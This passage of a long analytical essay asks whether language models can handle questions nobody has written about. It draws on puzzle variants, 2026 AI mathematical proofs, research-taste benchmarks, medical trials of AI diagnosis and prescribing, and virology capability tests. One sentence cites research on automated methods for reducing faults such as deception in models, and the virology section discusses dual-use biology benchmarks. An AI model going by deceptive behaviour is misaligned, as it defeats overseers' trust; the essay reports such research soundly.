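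P(car in A and host opens C) = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

P(car in B and host opens C) = 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

Once he has opened C, the car is therefore twice as likely to be in B as in A.

| Contestant's choice | Chance of a car | Chance of a goat |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Change to B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Take the open box C, if the rules allow it | 0 | 1 |

If a car is worth *c* to the contestant and a goat is worth *g*, changing from A to B gains on average

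(2/3 *c* + 1/3 *g*) − (1/3 *c* + 2/3 *g*) = (*c* − *g*)/3

This is positive when the car is worth more and negative when the goat is worth more. Two of the people who advised staying gave sensible advice based on a wrong calculation, that A and B were equally likely to hold the car. The models calculated correctly but gave poor advice because they didn't account for what the contestant wanted.

The main problem with this comparison is that the people and the models did not face the same task. Collins and Thorne explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people before asking them the new version, whereas the models received only the new version. Hearing the puzzle again with an apocalypse added would lead people to suppose that the apocalypse was there for a reason. The small sample of ten people is less of a worry. If the 30 answers had been assigned at random, the chance of all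 ten goat answers going to the people would have been about one in 30 million. But the 20 models were far from independent of one another, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

The question is also ambiguous about whether the contestant should want the car. The car is the prize in the Monty Hall game, which the survivors have agreed to play, and it might still offer shelter or spare parts. The models' answer is right if the contestant wants the car, though a careful adviser would have mentioned the other reading. The answer would be clear if the petrol had run out and the contestant was starving. A model that still recommended box B in that version could not have been relying on a reasonable reading of the question.

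Collins and Thorne expected models to do better on their puzzle within a year or two, because people would by then have read and discussed it. A later success would therefore fit both their theory and the view that models had become better at reasoning. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by writing new variations, keeping them unpublished and giving them to old and new models. If Collins and Thorne are right, the new models should do about as badly as the old ones.

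### Too little discussion or too much

Errors on altered versions of well-known puzzles complicate the explanation. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent, as if this were the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's paradox, in which the cat starts out alive. Anand also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal. The model described several trips when one was enough, apparently because the well-known puzzle also includes a wolf and a cabbage.

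Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing. People have written so much about the familiar puzzle that a model gives the usual answer and misses the change. They acknowledge that overshadowing could also explain the apocalypse answers. In that case, the models failed because people had discussed a similar question too much, not because no one had discussed the new one.

If models fail on whatever nobody has discussed, they should fail on every really new question, but if overshadowing is the cause, they should fail mainly on new questions that look like famous old ones. Open problems in mathematics are a good test because a model can't copy their answers from the written record.

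### Proofs that nobody had written

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and that the results included full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's ordinary premium service.

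One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes it as a claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. Suppose each person in a crowd must wear a hat in one of *k* colours. Each rule links two people, and the first person's colour determines which colour the second must wear. If some choice of hats obeys every rule, a computer can find it easily by trying a colour for one person and following the rules from there. If the best choice breaks even a few rules, this method may follow one of those rules and assign wrong colours from that point on.

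The conjecture says that for any small fraction ε, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish these cases:

- some choice of hats obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules
- no choice of hats obeys more than ε of them

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. The result also settles how well computers can approximate the answers to many other problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

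In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the paper introduced a completely new code, a way of representing information so that a few random checks reveal errors. It was neither of the codes that specialists would have expected, and she called it "some alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written. It cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining how they could apply despite known obstacles. She needed an AI model to gather the main claims from different parts of the text.

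OpenAI's model did the mathematics but explained it badly, the reverse of Collins, who could discuss the physicists' work but could not do it. Moshkovitz would probably have picked out the machine within a page in an imitation game, and such a verbal test would have badly underrated it.

The model could not have copied a settled opinion either, because many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted the conjecture. Matrix multiplication is an even clearer case. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers the way schools teach takes about *n*³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to the blocks of a large table, his method lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it to about 2.37. OpenAI's October release included a method that used a completely different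 approach and had an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November OpenAI proved that no method can do better.

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that over the decades colleagues said they were extremely confident the true exponent was 2. A system that followed expert opinion would have agreed with them. In October the model also settled a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

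Other results confirmed what experts expected. In November an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The result rules out a class of quantum speed-ups. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that most specialists had never believed in them. AI systems have thus both confirmed and overturned expert opinion, as we would expect if the proofs depended on the mathematics and not on what people had said about it.

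The number of results also makes it hard to dismiss the proofs as a few lucky finds. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases.

Collins and Thorne could still point out that the models built these proofs from human ideas, and there is good evidence that they did. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Similarly, in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about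 how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant field, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

So the models depend heavily on what people have written. But Sauer had not written about those two problems, and he remarks that mathematicians also use the same few tricks again and again. Seeing that an old trick will work somewhere new is a large part of what they mean by originality. Collins and Thorne's argument would suggest that the intelligence in these proofs belongs entirely to the people whose ideas the model used, but the same reasoning would deny most mathematicians credit for their own theorems.

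### What a proof checker adds to reading

Mathematics also offers a quick and reliable way to find out whether an attempt has worked, which reading cannot provide. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in steps so small that a program can check each one against the rules of logic. The program accepts a proof only if every step passes, whoever wrote it. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's models in November runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. It settles the most famous open question about how the prime numbers are spaced. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to finish it.

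Even with a proof checker, people must make sure that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians meant by the original problem, because a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. This is often much easier than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's October results on the primes has a 199-page proof, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's library. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

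A checker also makes unreliable attempts useful. Suppose a model can prove a certain kind of lemma only once in every hundred independent tries. If it tries 100 times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After 500 tries, the chance of getting at least one good proof is more than 99 per cent. A checker program automatically finds that proof among hundreds of plausible failures, which a person would otherwise have to do. Its error messages can also help the model revise an attempt.

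In feedback training, an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the accepted proofs, and developers can then set harder problems. A model trained this way learns partly from proofs that no person has written, just as a chess program can learn by playing itself. It is hard to tell how much this training contributed to the October results, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of them.

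The proofs of 2026 show that Collins and Thorne are wrong to write, without qualification, that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. Their account of how models improve doesn't really explain the proofs either, although Collins and Thorne allow that better training can improve a model and say that they are explaining only one class of improvements.

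### Fields with fixed rules

Their paper does provide a basis for a reply. They describe molecular biology as a hypernormal science, one in which researchers agree so completely about procedures and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines that can master games with fixed rules should not contribute to such a field. Collins could say that mathematics is the extreme case, and that we can learn little from its proofs about sciences where researchers still argue over what counts as a result.

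This reply is right about checking proofs. Mathematicians almost always agree in the end about whether a proof is valid, while physicists may argue for years about whether an odd signal is noise. The reply is much less convincing about finding proofs. Mathematicians can use the rules of logic to check a step, but those rules don't determine which step to take. Collins and Thorne describe a hypernormal science as one in which only time and resources limit progress, not creativity. Yet specialists had spent a quarter of a century on the Unique Games Conjecture without finding the code that the AI proof used.

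Collins and Thorne also write that any field in which computers contribute knowledge "must be close to" hypernormal. If they decide which fields are hypernormal by seeing where machines succeed, no success could count against their claim. The claim would be stronger if they listed the hypernormal fields in advance.

Another reply is that mathematics involves more than valid proofs. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their work. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the October release, which they call industrial pollution because hundreds of unreadable papers compete for the limited attention of the people who would have to understand them.

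Their argument shows that producing proofs falls short of practising mathematics as mathematicians do. It does not show that any of the proofs is wrong, since a computer-checked proof stays correct even if nobody reads it. Aaronson reported the day after the release that hardly anyone yet understood any of the proofs. He later added that people who did understand them could use the new ideas for many other things. Moshkovitz's complaints about the writing matter for the same reason. She had a proof that the conjecture was true, but still had to work out what she could learn from it.

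### Judging research before the results are in

OpenAI's model also worked from a list of problems that people had already judged important. The physicists who dismissed the fringe paper were making the same kind of judgement about what deserves attention. Lean cannot check such judgements.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models' judgements of research proposals match those of experienced researchers. They used a model to generate proposals for research on AI safety and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in. This left 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77 per cent of these preferences.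 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60 per cent, while guessing would give 50.

With 92 pairs, Fable 5's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so its true rate could be anywhere from chance to 70 per cent.

A test with a different standard gave nearly the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate coding agent carried them out in every case, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. By this measure, models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

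Both tests are meant to measure "taste", but a choice scores well in TasteVal if it leads to a good result, and in TASTE if it matches the judgment of experienced people. A model in TasteVal also sees how each experiment turns out before choosing the next. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner also gave AI agents feedback as they worked. The agents devised training methods to reduce ten known faults in other models, such as deception, and got a score after every attempt. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not help.

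Collins could take Fable 5's low score on TASTE as support, since safety researchers may have learned from one another a sense of what is worth doing that they have never written down. But experts can agree and still be wrong, as the specialists who were sure about matrix multiplication discovered. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study might share a prejudice that the models lack. Carrying out both proposals in a number of pairs would test this by showing which ones produce something useful.

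*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to such a test by using later publications. Six models read the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers published in those areas in 2026. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from models rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared.

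We would expect this gap between talking and judging if models had learned how researchers write more thoroughly than how they choose what to pursue. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because researchers had a year to drop whatever failed before they published. Expected success is also still a matter of opinion. Even so, the finding agrees with a smaller test in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading scholar in the field. The newest models designed better studies but mostly did not choose better questions.

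### Rules that experts follow without stating them

If researchers do carry unwritten knowledge about what is worth pursuing, a model might still recover it by studying their choices. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutors. They used 700 online conversations with primary-school pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Each mistake is paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

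In one conversation, a pupil works out 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. A tutor could give the right answer, 56, or ask the pupil to start with 6 × 9. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and condensed what they said into three steps for dealing with mistakes. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o examples of the conversations and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to five mistakes each, after giving different groups different guidance.

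The guidance GPT-4o drew from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own account did. It also helped GPT-4o write better replies. As Polanyi would have predicted, the experts evidently did things they had not managed to put into words, but the model could put some of them into words for other people to use. The improvement was mainly in how tutors spoke to the pupil.

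GPT-4o wrote the guidance and also scored the replies, so its scoring may have been biased towards the kind of tutoring it recommended. Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate 40 of the conversations as a check on the scoring. The scores were for how useful, caring and human a reply seemed, and nobody measured whether a child learned any arithmetic.

These tutors also worked by typing, so the record contained their actual tutoring, not just a description of it. Experts can leave plenty of evidence of their tacit knowledge in text. The physicists' conversations over coffee left no such evidence, but their emails did. Collins often could not tell from those emails how seriously to take a sender he did not know. A model trained on decades of the physicists' correspondence, and on a record of which claims later held up, might learn to tell. Researchers could test this by asking it about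 claims from years not covered by its training data, with a few fringe papers mixed in.

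## Medicine: examination answers and the care of patients

Before treating patients alone, a medical student must pass written exams, question and examine actors who pretend to be ill, and treat real patients under a senior doctor. Researchers have tried language models at all three stages, so in medicine we can compare how a model answers exam questions with what happens when somebody relies on its answers.

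### Questions that come with the facts

The usual written test for models is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers compiled from medical licensing examinations. A typical question describes a patient's symptoms and test results and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The pass mark is about 60 per cent. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6 per cent in late 2022, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 80 per cent a few months later. Both were general-purpose models that had learned medicine from their training text along with many other subjects.

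General models have since overtaken some products made for doctors. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised clinical tools on every test. In one test, clinicians rated answers to real queries.

These scores are good evidence of medical knowledge. But the question's writer has already done much of a doctor's work by finding out that the patient has been abroad, listening to his chest and omitting most of what he said as irrelevant. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* that written examinations do not reliably predict clinical competence even for human trainees.

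### Asking a chatbot about a headache

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether models help people at home decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The three doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

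In the autumn of 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two medical scenarios as if the problem were their own. The researchers randomly gave them GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to consult, or put them in a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

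The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' results in this test with what they mentioned in conversation with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | Chose the best action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
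| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their answers and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the best action about as often but did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people with models named a relevant condition (odds of 0.5), about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so (odds of 0.88).

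Working alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but they mentioned one in only about 69 per cent of conversations with participants. Participants then left it out of many of their final answers. This second drop, of at least 34 percentage points, was larger than the first, of about 26.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. When two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words,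 the models told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 39 per cent were relevant, so participants were hardly better at picking out the relevant suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

A written examination would not have revealed these problems. The researchers gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models usually passed. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20 per cent of its users answered that scenario correctly. Replacing the human participants with a second language model did not reveal the problems either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time,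 but their success on a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

The participants were not ill, and they had a full description of the case. A frightened person with a real headache might take more care over the answer, but would have to work out which sensations to mention. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but think it unclear whether their users would do better. A model that asked more questions could prevent much of the first loss. Preventing the second would also require advice that people recognise as right and act on.

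Even working alone, the models chose the best action only 56 per cent of the time on average. They were much better at identifying what might be wrong than at judging how urgently someone needed help.

### Consulting with actors

Doctors learn to ask about things a patient has not thought to mention. Medical schools test this with an objective structured clinical examination, in which examiners score a candidate's consultations with trained actors. Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) for such consultations. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared it with primary care doctors on 149 scenarios. All consultations were by typed chat, which put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were not used to it.

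Nagda and colleagues moved the examination to video calls. They built the new version of AMIE on Google's Gemini models and divided it into three parts. One part talks to the patient and uses only the last five seconds of video, so that it can reply quickly. Another watches longer stretches of the call and lists any signs of illness, such as a cough. The third tracks possible diagnoses and what to ask or examine next. In a test for pronator drift, AMIE asks the patient to hold out both arms with the palms up and close both eyes. If one arm sinks and turns inwards, the patient may have a weakness caused by a problem in the brain.

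Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scenarios, and ten doctors took the same cases as AMIE. Another 20 doctors scored the consultations. The last five rows of the table give the percentage of points earned on checklists written for each case.

| | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Taking a history | 86% | 78% |
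| Observing and examining | 74% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Planning treatment | 79% | 67% |
| Communicating | 85% | 68% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for the first three diagnoses. AMIE and the doctors both took about nine minutes per consultation, so longer questioning does not explain AMIE's better results. The result is strong evidence that a model can question a cooperative patient well. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to do this, but they were general-purpose products that mostly answered what people asked, while AMIE's developers had designed it to take a history.

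AMIE's largest lead over the doctors was in examining the patient. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the doctors, who usually examine people in person, were not used to guiding a patient through an examination by video. In a clinic, they could have pressed on the patient's abdomen themselves. The scores therefore show that AMIE was better at examining patients by video, but they cannot show that it examines patients better than a doctor in the same room.

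AMIE also missed things a doctor might have seen. An actor playing a patient with a bad right knee showed the left one instead, and AMIE did not notice. In separate automated tests on short clips, it scored 24 per cent on tremors, 29 per cent on mood and facial expression, and 3 per cent on nystagmus, a rapid flickering of the eyes. Actors can wince or limp on request, but they can't produce an enlarged liver or a heart murmur, so an examination with actors leaves out many of the signs doctors look for.

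Nagda and colleagues also ran the 100 scenarios with a typed version of AMIE. It earned fewer points for examining patients but was about as accurate in its diagnoses, so in these cases a good conversation was usually enough to find the diagnosis. This may be partly because each case began as a written description, and the actors had learned what to say when asked the right question.

### A hundred patients in Boston

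In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried an earlier, text-based version of AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each of the 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript and a summary of the chat.

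A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or very upset. None of the physicians had to. They did step in with remarks on three occasions, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. A hundred conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. If three in every 100 conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none:

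0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Two patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, three doctors read the medical records eight weeks later and determined the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90 per cent of cases, and ranked it first in 56 per cent. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so those comparisons relied on a doctor's opinion.

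Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. They found the two similar in quality and safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The similarity is impressive because AMIE had only the chat to go on, while the doctors had seen the patients. However, most of the doctors had read AMIE's list before the appointment and could have taken ideas from it. It makes sense that the doctors' plans were more practical, since a workable plan may depend on how soon the clinic can arrange a scan or what the patient is likely to put up with.

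The study also left out some of the harder cases. The clinic's staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and people seeking help with their mental health. Two patients had to leave the study when the chat showed that they wanted to discuss a different problem from the one they had booked for. Unlike actors, who keep to the complaint in their script, real patients may be embarrassed to tell the receptionist the true reason for their visit.

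### A second opinion in Nairobi

AMIE's diagnoses in Boston did not replace anyone's care, and the study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use it. Researchers in Kenya have come closer to finding out whether a model's advice improves patients' health. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year under supervision. Penda's AI Consult sends the officers' notes to GPT-4o as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must read a red warning before continuing, but they can ignore the advice.

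Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of the patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

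Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial with patients' health as its main outcome, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group.

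After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the comparison leaned in the tool's favour instead. The odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it, but the 95 per cent range ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might have prevented many failures or made no difference. Treatment succeeded for about 98 per cent of patients in both groups, which left the tool little room to improve on the officers.

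The tool clearly improved the officers' notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when an officer had used it. But officers using it were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure, so a tool that comments on notes as people write them may improve the notes more than the care.

Like the members of the public, the officers often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. The officers fully followed it in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Better advice would not have helped much in the rest unless Penda also found out why trained people did not fully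 follow the advice.

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that an AI tool helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would ordinarily have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri had listened to the child's chest with a stethoscope and heard a whooshing sound. The tool worked from typed notes, so it depended on her for findings like this one.

### Prescribing for acne in Utah

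In Boston and Nairobi a clinician made every decision about treatment, but Utah has begun to let an AI system make some of them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has authorised an app from Nolla Health to prescribe for acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. The app can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne.

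Supervision loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. The app then prescribes on its own, with a physician reviewing each decision afterwards, until it has treated up to 500 patients. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample, while the company's account, in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), gives 10 per cent of prescriptions each month.

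To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It reports that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96 per cent of the app's recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the right answers were. If nine patients in ten needed the same cream, an app that always recommended it would reach 90 per cent agreement. A physician who sees the app's choice first may also approve a reasonable treatment that she would not have chosen. A more informative test would have physicians prescribe for the same patients without seeing the app's choice.

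The requirement of no serious adverse events is also a weak check on rare harms. If one patient in 500 had a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 would be

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

This is a good reason to start with mild acne, where serious harm is unlikely, but it also means we would learn little from a clean record there about whether to trust the system with riskier drugs.

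The stages resemble how a junior doctor earns independence. In the Boston clinic, for instance, a resident (a doctor still in training) could see a patient, but a senior doctor had to oversee the final plan. As a junior doctor's decisions prove sound, the senior doctor can check fewer in advance and discuss more afterwards. Both arrangements rest on the sensible principle that people should earn trust by doing the work rather than by answering questions about it.

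But the senior doctor learns more from each case than the app's reviewers can. She can examine the patient herself and discover that the junior doctor missed a lump or forgot to ask about pregnancy. A reviewer who sees only the questionnaire and the photographs tends to miss whatever the app missed. The senior doctor can also ask the junior why he chose a treatment, and he can use what she tells him with his next patient, who may have a different complaint. A correction to the app helps later patients only if the company changes the system, and even then probably only patients with acne.

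A junior doctor also has to answer for her decisions, as the director of LIGO does and Collins does not. If she prescribes carelessly, she can lose her licence and has to face the patient. An app can't be held to account in this way, so the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company that owns it fully responsible for running the service and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of use. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but the app does not have a doctor's reasons to hesitate over an odd case, so its designers have to decide in advance which cases it should hand over to a person.

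Another Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions from the company Legion Health, includes such rules. The system must pass the patient to a human clinician if the patient asks or if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, among other things. It may miss these signs if the patient never mentions them, and then the rule doesn't work. The Utah Department of Commerce also requires the system to agree with physicians on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

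Doctors in Utah have disputed whether even a repeat prescription is routine. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The board, which had learned of the pilot only after it began, argued that each renewal requires a new judgement about the dose, side effects and other drugs, and that patients who go without this review may stay on unsuitable treatment for years. The board has an interest in keeping this work for its profession, but part of its objection is easy to verify. Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, so whoever renews it needs to know the patient's current blood pressure. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure this but Doctronic's system cannot.

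## Laboratory biology: written troubleshooting and work at the bench

Biologists, like doctors, learn much of their work by doing it beside someone more experienced. A researcher who grows human cells in a dish must keep bacteria out each time she opens it and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Written methods rarely explain either skill fully, just as the articles about the TEA laser left out the length of a lead. Bench work is therefore a standard example of tacit knowledge. It is also a good test case, because whether the cells survive doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers can compare what a model writes about an experiment with what happens when somebody carries it out.

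### Questions about failed experiments

Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure some of this knowledge in writing. Virologists wrote questions about laboratory methods and experiments that had gone wrong. This is a sensible choice because published papers mostly describe experiments that worked, and people tend to learn what can go wrong when it happens to them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require images, so anyone taking the full test must also interpret some of what a biologist would see. Many published scores for models cover only the other 107 questions.

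Each question has four to ten statements, and the respondent must pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 answers, so a guesser would be right about 3 per cent of the time. Experts who had not seen the questions had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could look up anything, but could not ask a colleague or a language model. They answered 22 per cent correctly.

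OpenAI's model o3 did much better. In early 2025 it outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports results for 27 models, each run ten times on eight biology tests. On the text-only virology questions, o3 scored twice as well as the experts, and the best score rose more than fourfold across models released between late 2022 and April 2025.

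These results are strong evidence that a model can acquire a good deal of practical laboratory knowledge without doing laboratory work. The test measures what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but usually don't. It cannot measure a virologist's manual skill. It also doesn't test whether a model can notice that an experiment has failed or decide which details to mention, because the question's writer has already done both, as the writer of a medical examination does.

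The experts' low score is another reason for caution. A virologist who ticks one wrong statement gets no credit, although in her own laboratory she might get the experiment working after looking at the dish and trying two remedies. The test allows only one answer, based on a written description, so it leaves out much of how people troubleshoot.

### Novices who outscored experts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use the models' knowledge. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered short biology questions, alternating between tasks with access to several leading models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program and had scientific or technical backgrounds, did longer computational tasks, usually one each.

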